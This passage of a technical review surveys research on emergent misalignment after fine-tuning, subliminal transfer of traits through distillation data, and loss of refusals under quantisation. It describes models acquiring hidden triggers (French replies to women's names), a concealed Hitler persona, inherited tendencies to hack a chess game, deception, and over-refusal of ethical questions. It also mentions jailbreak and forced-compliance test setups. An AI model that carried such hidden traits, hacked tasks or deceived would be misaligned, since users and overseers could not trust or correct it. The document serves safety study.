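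Erosion of safety training probably contributes to the low rates of misalignment seen after harmless fine-tuning, but it doesn't fully explain the founding result. If it did, a misaligned model should behave much like the pretrained model it came from. Zhang and colleagues compared the two question by question and found an average correlation of only about 0.3 between their harmlessness scores, so the pretrained model's scores account for roughly a tenth of the variation. Erosion also doesn't easily explain why a model that has only been pretrained, with no chat training to forget, becomes misaligned after training on insecure code but not on secure code. Finally, the misaligned models keep refusing harmful requests, which would be unexpected if they had lost their safety training.

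### Overtraining

Schreiber and Goldstein argue that misalignment comes from training for too long. They trained twelve open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on secure and insecure code. They had each model complete 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. A model counted as misaligned if its insecure version scored significantly worse than its secure version. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, counted as misaligned in both of two training runs. Three others did in one run.

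This gave seven runs with misalignment. For each, the researchers looked for the last saved checkpoint at which the difference was not yet significant. By that checkpoint, the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task in five runs, and 75% and 87% in the other two. In one run, for example, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task after 8 of 40 steps and became misaligned only afterwards.

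Customers who fine-tune GPT-4o through OpenAI's service can't choose a checkpoint this way, so Schreiber and Goldstein reduced the learning rate to 3% of the default. The alignment gap between the secure and insecure versions shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56 on a ten-point scale, and the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task.

Early stopping failed for medical advice. All twelve models became misaligned, on average after learning only 39% of the task, and none could reach 90% without misalignment. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar link with risky financial advice. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with many learning-rate schedules and found no clear example of a run that learned the task equally well with less misalignment. Bad medical or financial advice is already close to the harmful answers that these tests count, so it may be hard for a model to learn the task without becoming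 misaligned.

Betley and colleagues doubted that early stopping would help even for code. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the secure and insecure models began to diverge in misalignment after about 40 steps, while performance on the task was still improving. The disagreement may come from the choice of model or from how much task performance one is willing to give up. The method also treats a non-significant difference as no difference. When Schreiber and Goldstein used adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one.

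Overtraining describes when misalignment appears better than it explains why it takes the form it does. A model that trains too long on secure code doesn't start threatening people, so something about the insecure code must determine the form. The persona account, in which intent determines which persona the model adopts, is currently the best candidate explanation, but no one has tested all four accounts on the same models and data.

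### How much do the rates depend on the judge?

In most of these experiments, a judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50. The coherence requirement is meant to exclude nonsense.

Small choices in this procedure can greatly change the result. Gupta and colleagues used different judges and rules to rescore the same answers from the model trained on unpopular tastes, and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. For a model trained on bad legal advice, the rate was 26.9% if a score of exactly 30 counted as aligned and 42.0% if it counted as misaligned. The gap is this large because judges tend to give round scores, so many answers score exactly at the threshold.

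A better method is to average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If it assigns 30 a probability of 0.6 and 20 a probability of 0.4, the average is 26, which counts as misaligned under either rule. For the legal model, this method gave a misalignment rate of 32.7% whether or not scores on the boundary counted as misaligned. Rates from papers that used different judges or questions still can't be compared directly.

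### EMERGE

Several of the same researchers at ETH Zürich later built a benchmark called EMERGE, described in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). It replaces a single misalignment rate with separate measures of eight behaviours: abusive content, hostility to humans, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. Two judge models from different families score the answers to its 3,202 test items, using a separate set of criteria for each behaviour.

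EMERGE addresses two problems with earlier tests. The first is that any fine-tuning might have some effect, so for twelve of the thirteen training sets EMERGE also trains a matched control on the same prompts with good answers. The controls hardly changed, so neither the test prompts nor the training topics can explain the results. The second problem is that a model trained on insecure code would naturally do badly on a request for malware, so EMERGE sorts the test items into 15 subject areas and drops any items in the same area as the training data. If fewer than 100 items remain for a behaviour, it leaves that behaviour out.

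The benchmark measures each change as a fraction of the headroom, meaning how much worse the starting model could have become:

shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

In this part of the report, "shift" has EMERGE's meaning, not the plain difference in rates. Suppose a model deceives in 60% of cases before fine-tuning and 80% afterwards. The shift is 0.20/0.40 = 0.50. If another behaviour rises from 5% to 25%, the increase is also 20 percentage points, but the shift is only 0.20/0.95 = 0.21. The formula therefore makes changes in common behaviours look larger. This affects the deception results, because the starting models already had rates of 46% to 70% on the deception items.

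Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models with LoRA on each of the thirteen datasets. These are the averages over the datasets, with capability and coherence in percentage points:

| Model | Average shift | Deception shift | Change in capability | Change in coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
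| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Most models became worse in several ways at once, but Gemma-4-31B changed mainly in deception. The smallest shifts were in help with weapons. Part of Ministral's large shift may be a loss of ability, since the judges use reference answers to score deception, hallucination, sycophancy and discrimination, and a model that knows less will get more of these questions wrong. Models also lost coherence, and because EMERGE excludes incoherent answers, its misalignment scores for some models are based on a much smaller and possibly unrepresentative set.

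Fine-tuning barely changed Qwen3.8-27B's overall rate of misaligned behaviour, which went from 0.135 to 0.137 across all thirteen datasets. The researchers checked that the fine-tuning had converged and that the LoRA weights were active during the test. They suggest that the architecture may be responsible. Only 16 of the model's 64 layers use ordinary attention, and the other 48 move information between tokens with a state-space model instead. LoRA changed the MLPs in every layer but did not change the state-space mechanism.

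They did not test this explanation. Capability, coherence and refusals also barely changed, so an especially robust character is a less likely explanation than the simpler one that this form of fine-tuning had little effect on the model's general behaviour. Training the state-space parts as well, or all the weights, would help distinguish between the two explanations.

The eight original questions are a reasonable measure of how much a model has changed overall. Across the 104 fine-tuned models, the rate on those questions correlated at 0.84 with EMERGE's average shift. The questions are much worse at showing which behaviours changed. Among pairs of models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Fine-tuning on insecure code gave an average rate of 0.00 across models on the eight questions, but still shifted discrimination by 0.18.

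That zero fits with Schreiber and Goldstein, who rarely found misalignment from insecure code in smaller open models. They also report a correlation of 0.67 between model size and misalignment, whereas EMERGE shows no clear relationship. The two findings can be reconciled because the correlation depends on models above 200 billion parameters, and the largest model in EMERGE has 70 billion. An important limitation of EMERGE is that each model was trained only once on each dataset, so its confidence intervals don't include the variation between training runs.

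### Preventing or removing the behaviour

Early stopping and lower learning rates are the simplest precautions. Other methods act on the model's internals. Schreiber and Goldstein report that Casademunt and colleagues reduced misalignment about tenfold in two models by removing unwanted concepts during training, though someone has to interpret each model's features first.

Editing the weights afterwards seems harder. Nadaf tried three ways of removing the persona directions from the weights of misaligned models, and none worked. After one of these edits, the same amount of steering as before was enough to bring the behaviour back. Nadaf also cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a model away from the persona direction during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. They suggest that training compensates for the constant steering.

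Developers are more likely to change the data. They can mix good examples in with the bad ones, follow the bad training with good training, or use inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour expected, such as telling the model that it is malicious. This is meant to tie the behaviour to the instruction, so that the model behaves well without it. Dubiński and colleagues tested all three methods and found that each reduced misalignment on the standard questions. But in many cases the misalignment returned when the prompt resembled the training data, which they call conditional misalignment.

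In one experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip, rather than bored on a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

Insecure code had a larger effect. When the training data contained up to 90% insecure code and the rest was ordinary helpful conversations, GPT-4o's misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% on the standard questions. When a system prompt asked for answers as a Python string, the rate was 25.0%, and it was 22.3% even with only 20% insecure code. The helpful conversations had apparently taught the model to behave well only in some contexts.

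Further training on helpful data was more successful. A GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time with the coding prompt, and about a tenth as often without it. This is a large improvement, although the original model gave no misaligned answers.

Inoculation prompting had stranger effects in a study by Dubiński and colleagues. They trained GPT-4.1 models on 90 harmless-looking facts that match Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner, all in a distinctive format, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. When asked their name in that format, the models claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then trained ten models with an added instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without that instruction at test time, seven of the ten claimed to be Hitler in at most 1% of answers.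 With it, the models claimed to be Hitler in nearly all answers. Telling them never to adopt unexpected characters also led them to claim to be Hitler in a substantial share of answers. Results varied greatly between training runs, and when the researchers used a differently worded inoculation prompt, only instructions very close to it triggered the behaviour.

Inoculation may work better when a model trains on its own answers, as in reinforcement learning. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained to give false answers to trivia questions under a prompt that told it to do so. When another model had written the training answers, repeating this prompt at test time made 21.6% of GPT-4.1's answers to the standard questions misaligned. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the figure was 11.6%, and similar or opposite prompts had no effect. DeepSeek-V3.1 also benefited from training on its own answers,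 but Qwen3-32B did not.

A developer who uses any of these methods should therefore also test the model on prompts that share the format, topic and system prompt of the suspect data. This is straightforward when the developer knows which data are suspect, but if a large training set contains a few bad examples that nobody noticed, the developer won't know which contexts to try.

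## What does a student model inherit from its teacher?

Training data can change a model's behaviour even when no single example in it is bad. The clearest cases come from distillation, which developers use to pass a skill, such as solving mathematics problems, from a teacher model to a student. The student can also pick up the teacher's other traits, including some that are not visible in the data.

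### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

In the fullest form of distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Developers often soften both models' probabilities first, by dividing the logits by a temperature T above 1, and then minimise:

distillation loss = T² × KL(teacher from student), averaged over token positions

Suppose the teacher gives three tokens logits of 4, 2 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At a temperature of 2, they are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the student learns more about how the teacher ranks the less likely tokens. Raising the temperature to T also divides the gradients by roughly T², and the factor in front of the formula compensates for this.

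A developer who can get only the teacher's text trains the student on it with ordinary SFT. Each training token is then a single draw from the teacher's distribution. With enough draws at temperature 1, this pulls the student towards the same probabilities as training on the full distribution would, but the training signal is much noisier.

The noise can matter a great deal. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) taught a Qwen3.6 model to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, a skill it could not have learned in pretraining. Its predictions accounted for 92% of the variation in the outputs. This model then acted as the teacher, continuing lists of words and answering everyday requests. The researchers removed all digits and words related to the task. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens accounted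 for 38% of the variation, compared with 27% for a simple linear formula. A student trained on the sampled text accounted for none of it, although it learned to answer with four whole numbers, which the starting model almost never did. The effects were weaker with two other random networks.

Training on the teacher's text was enough to strengthen a skill the student already had. When the teacher had learned to count letters, training a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated requests raised the student's letter-counting accuracy from 27% to 44%, and to 60% with LoRA restricted to the attention layers. Training on the starting model's answers made no difference.

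On-policy distillation is a third arrangement, in which the student writes the text and the teacher only supplies probabilities for it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used this method with a teacher that had a favourite animal, and the student acquired the preference from text it had written itself. The signal was fairly visible, since the teacher ranked tokens related to the animal among its ten most likely more than a hundred times as often as the starting model did. Removing 43 animal-name tokens from the loss greatly reduced the transfer but did not end it.

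### Refusals and bias in distilled reasoning models

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with matched chat models. On adversarial prompts asking for harmful content, the chat models withstood 80% of attacks and the distilled reasoning models withstood 20%.

The researchers also tested models trained by SFT on written-out reasoning, which overlaps with distillation when a stronger model wrote the reasoning. The toxicity score of these models' answers rose from 17.7% to 41.9%. Stereotyping hardly changed under ordinary prompts, but rose from 1.8% to 6.9% when the prompt invited bias without naming a group. Accuracy on short ethical questions fell from 59% to 26%, mainly because the models refused 83% of the questions, so the drop looks more like a failure to answer than worse moral judgement.

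If a student model has a fault that a chat model lacks, comparing the two can't show whether the student inherited the fault from its teacher or lost a good behaviour in training. Sometimes the starting model never had that behaviour because it had only been pretrained, as was the case for most of DeepSeek's distilled R1 models. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers need to run the same test on the teacher, the student and the starting model.

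*SafeSteer* (2026) also compares a teacher, its student and the starting model, but its teacher is a model steered towards refusing rather than a reasoning model. On 805 harmless requests, the teacher refused nearly everything, while neither the student nor the starting model refused too often. The paper reports that the student still learned to be safer, so it inherited only part of the teacher's behaviour.

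A student can also keep behaviours it had before learning from its teacher. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) studies students that learn from a teacher to reason about safety before answering. The students were less safe than their teachers, and the gap didn't simply grow or shrink with the teacher's ability. The paper attributes some of the unsafe answers to the model each student was built from.

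Students may also copy the form of a teacher's reasoning without all of its function. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that whether a distilled Llama model refused depended on the opening sentence of its reasoning, while refusal in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B developed gradually. The paper suggests distillation as one explanation, but the two models differ in many other ways.

### A preference passed on through numbers

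In subliminal learning, a student acquires a teacher's trait from data that have nothing to do with the trait. Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect and published it in *Nature* in 2026, in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the main experiment:

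1. Give the teacher a system prompt saying that it loves a certain animal.
2. Have it continue 30,000 lists of random numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything but numbers in the right format, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. Fine-tune a student on these numbers. It starts as the same model as the teacher, but without the system prompt.
5. Train a control student on numbers from the unprompted model, and ask both students for their favourite animal.

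The effect can be very large, but it is erratic. In a test with politicians instead of animals, Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 78% of answers after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured him, compared with 0.06% for the control. But students of teachers that favoured dogs, elephants or tigers named those animals less often than the control did, and Ministral-8B showed almost no effect with any trait. Training also disrupted the Qwen model more generally, reducing the share of valid answers about animals from 99% to about half.

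Two results suggest that the teacher's preference is not passed on through a readable code in the numbers. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) had another model remove every list with a link to cats, such as a 9 for a cat's nine lives or character codes that spell "cat", and the student still picked up the preference for cats. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's lists from the control's, and it did little better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.53.

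A pattern too faint to see in one list of numbers may still be present across thousands of lists. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones, preserving only how often each number appeared. In small Pythia models, 40–92% of the transfer survived, but in OLMo models only 5–36% did. Frequencies therefore carry much of the signal in some models and little in others. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises earlier work by Schrodi and colleagues, which traced the transfer to "divergence tokens", the rare positions where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. Leaving these out of training removed most of the transfer.

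Students can inherit more dangerous traits in the same way, including the misalignment described in the previous section. In *Beyond Owls*, a teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's numbers answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts, and never for prompts with men's names or no names. Another teacher cheated in a chess game it could win only by hacking. Its students tried to hack in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the starting model and at most 7% for students of control teachers.

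### Does the student have to start from the same model?

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between different models, such as from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Later evidence suggests that transfer between models is possible but much weaker. Tang and colleagues tested pairs of Pythia models with 160 million parameters that shared their initial random weights, the order of their pretraining data, both or neither. They counted the students that gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did:

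| Teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights and data order | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Even the result in the bottom row is well above chance. Preferences also passed between Pythia and OLMo models, which have different architectures. A common starting point therefore isn't necessary for transfer, but it makes a very large difference.

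### The one-step argument

There is a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose fine-tuning has moved the teacher's weights by a small amount d from the weights that it shares with the student. Let J be the table of derivatives that gives how much each output changes when each weight rises slightly. To a good approximation, the two models' outputs then differ by Jd. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce half the squared difference, with learning rate η:

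student's step = η × JᵀJd

(student's step) · d = η × dᵀJᵀJd = η × |Jd|² ≥ 0

The result is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative. Whatever the training inputs are, the student's weights never move away from the teacher's. They stay the same only if the teacher's change has no effect on its outputs for those inputs.

Suppose a model has two weights and one output. The derivatives of the output with respect to the weights are J = (1, 2), and training changed the teacher's weights by d = (3, −1). Then Jd = 1, and the student moves in the direction (1, 2). Its second weight moves in the opposite direction to the teacher's, but its step still has a positive dot product with d, since (1 × 3) + (2 × −1) = 1. If the teacher acquired its trait in a single gradient step, d is the direction that strengthens the trait fastest, so the student's step strengthens it too, or at worst leaves it unchanged.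 This is no longer guaranteed if the student starts from different weights, because its derivatives are then different.

The argument covers only the first step and doesn't establish how large the effect is. It also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales each weight's step separately. In the example, shrinking the first weight's step to a tenth gives (0.1, 2), and the inner product becomes −1.7. The most serious gap is that the argument doesn't apply to most of the experiments on language models, in which the teacher is given a system prompt. Such a teacher has exactly the same weights as the student, so d is zero.

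Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested subliminal learning over many training steps. The teacher was a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Although the student never trained on a digit, it recognised 55% of them on average over 100 runs, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

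At each step, the researchers compared the gradient for matching the teacher with the gradient for recognising digits. The cosine similarity between the two was positive on 78% of steps, but averaged only 0.0075 on a scale from −1 to 1. When they removed the part of each step that pointed towards better digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. Some fall was likely, since the intervention removes what helps with digits. Still, the experiment shows that a tiny but persistent agreement between gradients can add up to a skill, at least in this small network.

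### The steering-vector account

Blank and colleagues offer an explanation that also covers teachers with a system prompt. They propose that the prompt acts much like a steering vector added to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns to add a similar vector by itself. To test this, they calculated two vectors:

teacher vector = average activation with the trait prompt − average with a neutral prompt

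student vector = average activation after fine-tuning − average before

During training, the student vector came to point in much the same direction as the teacher vector. Removing the teacher vector while the teacher wrote its numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer, and steering an unprompted teacher with the vector caused transfer. Undoing the change along the student vector in the trained student removed more than half of the preference.

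The account also helps predict which traits transfer. Across 16 animals, students generally learned to prefer the ones whose vectors could steer the starting model (rank correlation 0.75). Vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect, and those preferences did not transfer. The account also explains why transfer between different models is weak. As a side effect, a vector changes which numbers a model chooses, and these changes differ from one model to another.

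A single vector does not explain all of the transfer, however. Blank and colleagues acknowledge that adding the student vector to the starting model does not fully reproduce the cat preference. Tang and colleagues could no longer detect a link between steering and transfer once they controlled for the strength of the teacher's own preference.

The skills in *Beyond Owls* are even harder to capture in one vector. On the random-network task, a vector trained for the purpose matched the student on ordinary test inputs, but on inputs outside the training range it accounted for 11% of the variation, compared with 29% for the student. In letter counting, when the count was outside the training range, the vector never produced a correct answer, while the student was right 11% of the time. A single vector seems to explain preferences well, but students can evidently acquire something more complicated.

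### Does it depend on LoRA or on the optimiser?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared under full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer under full fine-tuning, and none with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which applies one learning rate to every weight. They argue that a few LoRA weights with very large gradients dominate SGD's steps and obscure the weak signal, which Adam's rescaling preserves. If these findings held generally, a developer could prevent the transfer by choosing a different training method.

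Nief and colleagues' results don't seem to be general. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, point out that Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate for every rank, which was far too low for the smallest ranks. When the rate was tuned separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly.

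Plain SGD also produced transfer with 100,000 different lists, but not with 10,000 lists repeated for the same number of steps. Tang and colleagues obtained transfer in a small Pythia model using full fine-tuning with SGD.

Feng and colleagues suggest that anything that favours simple solutions helps the trait pass on. A student with little capacity, or with too much data to memorise, has to learn the general pattern behind the numbers, and a preference for cats may be the simplest change that produces it. In support of this, penalising large weights made a rank-256 student learn the preference about as well as an unpenalised rank-8 one. The researchers tuned each student's learning rate for the strongest trait, so their results show how large the effect can be, not what a typical developer would see. Still, a developer who distils on hundreds of thousands of examples cannot count on full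 fine-tuning to prevent the trait from passing on.

### Putting the trait into words before training

Since a reader can't see the trait in the numbers, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, search for the system prompt that best explains them. Suppose a teacher wrote the data under an unknown prompt. For any candidate prompt, the average loss of the same model on the data is:

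loss = a constant + KL(model with the true prompt from model with the candidate prompt)

The KL divergence is zero for the true prompt, so no other prompt can fit better on average. Nobody can try every possible prompt, so their method, SALVE, approximates the search:

1. Put 128 adjustable vectors where the system prompt would go, and train them to make the data as probable as possible.
2. Ask the same model to repeat its system prompt, which turns the vectors into readable text.
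3. Build this text sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that give the lowest loss on 256 training examples.

SALVE named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts when given number lists from teachers with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls. A similar earlier method succeeded in 7 attempts, and seven other methods never did. Choosing the best of many complete texts also succeeded 18 times, so SALVE's sentence-by-sentence search isn't essential for naming the animal.

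SALVE sometimes found the trait in data that did not affect an ordinary student, so it tests the data itself. This is useful because the same data may be harmless under one training method and harmful under another. SALVE was less reliable when the researchers had steered the teacher instead of prompting it. It might also fail for traits that no prompt can describe, and Dubiński and colleagues found no prompt that reproduced their students' new skills. The method also needs a model similar enough to the teacher to interpret the teacher's numbers.

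*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) concludes that finding and deleting the examples that transmit a trait doesn't reliably stop the student from inheriting it. Its attribution methods mostly found the most influential tokens, but training on the tokens they ranked lowest sometimes transferred as much of the trait as training on a random selection.

Inspecting the student after training can reveal which trait it acquired. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* does this using the LoRA update, without access to the training data. Behavioural tests also work, but their results depend on the prompt format. One student model trained by Nief and colleagues named the wolf in 50% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in 13% with no system prompt, close to the untrained model's 9%. The tests should also cover traits related to the teacher's, because students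 often acquire them, according to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026).

### Can a KL penalty prevent it?

Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, propose "liminal training", which penalises the student for drifting from its starting model early in training:

loss = SFT loss + λ × T² × KL(starting model from student)

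The weight λ is 1 during the first pass through the data, then falls steadily to zero over the remaining two, and the temperature T is 2. The researchers tested this on five models that learned to solve school mathematics problems from the reasoning of teachers with a favourite animal. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of the teacher's animal by 3.3 percentage points on average, and liminal training raised it by 0.9. The average gain in mathematics was nearly the same, at 22.2 points with liminal training and 23.0 with ordinary fine-tuning, though for Llama-3-8B it was 7 points smaller with liminal training. Penalties worked better early in training than late, and liminal training was more consistent than paraphrasing the prompts or freezing some layers.

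These figures average the animal's probability over the whole of training, so a method that only delayed the trait would also score well. Kitkana and Arora saw such a delay in the digit network. Liminal training slowed the student's learning at first, but learning sped up as the penalty faded, and the method lowered final accuracy only from 55% to 49%. But the penalty in the digit network covered only the three extra outputs and left the ten digit outputs free to change, whereas in a language model it covers every token, including the animal's name.

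Feng and colleagues found the opposite when they trained students with DPO on pairs of answers chosen to fit an owl-loving prompt. A larger penalty for moving away from the starting model strengthened the students' preference for owls, and penalties on the size of the weights also increased transfer. Perhaps a penalty reduces transfer only when it is strong enough to stop the student from matching the teacher closely, while a milder one encourages the simple solution that includes the trait. No one has tested the two kinds of penalty on the same data and models, so a developer who adds one should measure the trait with and without it.

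Using a teacher and student built from different models should weaken the transfer of traits through numbers, but it gives less protection when the student trains on ordinary prose. Feng and colleagues describe "phantom transfer". A teacher that favours, say, the United Kingdom answers everyday questions, and filters remove every answer that seems to refer to the country. Students from other model families can still pick up the preference. Later investigators found subtle traces of the preference in the remaining answers, which human readers and LLM judges could often recognise.

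## How do quantisation and pruning alter behaviour?

Fine-tuning and distillation change a model by training it. Developers usually quantise or prune a model without further training, and only to make it smaller or faster, so any change in behaviour is a side effect.

### Rounding to four bits

Four bits can represent 16 values. The simplest method, round-to-nearest, divides a weight matrix into small groups and spaces 16 values evenly over each group's range. Suppose the weights in one group run from −0.6 to 0.9. The step between neighbouring values is then 1.5/15 = 0.1, and a weight of 0.234 becomes:

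−0.6 + 0.1 × round((0.234 + 0.6)/0.1) = −0.6 + 0.1 × 8 = 0.2

The file stores the number 8 for this weight, and stores the step and the lowest value once for the whole group. With 64 weights in a group and 16 bits for each of those two numbers, the total is 4.5 bits per weight. A single large weight makes the rounding coarser for its whole group. If the largest weight in this group were 3.0, the step would be 0.24 and the weight in this example would be rounded to 0.12.

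GPTQ and AWQ, two popular quantisation methods, use a small sample of text to find which rounding errors most affect a layer's output. GPTQ rounds a matrix a few weights at a time and adjusts the weights not yet rounded to compensate for the error. Before rounding, AWQ scales up the weights that multiply the largest activations, so that these weights lose less precision, and scales down their inputs to match. GGUF is a file format for llama.cpp, a program that runs models on ordinary computers. It supports rounding schemes from Q8_0 down to Q2_K, where the digit is the approximate number of bits per weight. The Q4_K_M scheme keeps some matrices at higher precision and needs no sample text in its basic form.

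Most of these methods aim to keep each layer's output close to the original on average, which gives no special weight to refusals. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, tried to correct this. They rounded both weights and activations to four bits, which is harsher than rounding the weights alone, and added a training term that keeps the outputs close to the chat model's and away from those of its pretrained version. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about safety was 62.6% before rounding, 57.5% with the best existing method and 60.1% with the extra term. The gains for two other models were less than one point. Llama's perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, was slightly worse with the term, at 8.41 compared with 8.29. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among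 eight equally likely tokens.

### Good text, fewer refusals

People who publish a quantised model usually check whether it still writes well. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether this is enough. The audit covers 51 combinations of model and format, from six models with up to about seven billion parameters. In nine of them, text quality fell by less than two points or even improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by at least ten points:

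| Model | Format | Change in text quality | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

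Seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds are on this list. Two others, both of Qwen2.5-1.5B, refused less often and also produced worse text, so a quality check would have caught them. None of the six Q4_K_M builds is on the list, and their refusal rates, as scored by an LLM judge, changed by at most 2.7 points.

The large losses don't depend much on which judge labels the answers. Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 answers and agreed with the main judge on 89.9% of them, and Kadadekar reports that the classification of the dangerous builds didn't change. The smaller losses are less certain, because the main judge found no change larger than 8.2 points in any Q3_K_S build, which would put the Q3_K_S build in the table below the ten-point threshold.

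A more serious doubt about the AWQ and GPTQ results is that their unrounded baselines appear to come from the GGUF series, which ran in llama.cpp, while the AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in other software. Kübler and colleagues found that serving software alone can change a model's scores considerably. Text quality also improved by eight points, which would be a surprising effect of rounding and suggests that something else may have changed too. The audit shows that good text doesn't guarantee intact refusals in a finished build, but it is weaker evidence that the rounding methods caused the whole loss.

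### An experiment with matched errors

In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) tested whether the rounding itself matters or only the size of the error. Kaya compared quantised versions of Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B with versions whose weights had errors of the same size in a different pattern, and fixed the main tests in advance.

It had two settings. In the "forced start", the model received one of 562 harmful requests and the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, which it had to continue. A copy of the same model without its refusal direction generated these openings. In the "free start", the model received one of 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get around refusals, and began the answer itself.

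Kaya first tested 8-bit rounding. It had almost no effect on how well the models predicted text, but in the forced start only 7% to 35% of the answers stayed identical word for word. The judge's label changed on 9.6% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B, 10.1% for Llama-3.2-3B and 3.0% for Qwen3-4B. These changes went both ways, and no model's overall rate of harmful answers changed significantly. Rerunning the original weights gave identical text, so the software didn't cause the differences. Many answers are apparently so close to the boundary between refusing and complying that a tiny change in an early token is enough to switch them.

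With 4-bit round-to-nearest quantisation, churn roughly doubled and two models changed in opposite directions. Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content after a forced start in 24.2% of cases, up from 18.0% before quantisation. Llama-3.2-3B did not change in that setting, but it complied with 34.8% of the jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either setting.

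The size of the Qwen2.5-3B change is uncertain. Kaya also labelled some of the answers by hand, without knowing which model wrote them. These labels give an increase of 19.4 points (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4). The judge often missed harm in answers that the 128-token limit cut off just as the model began to comply.

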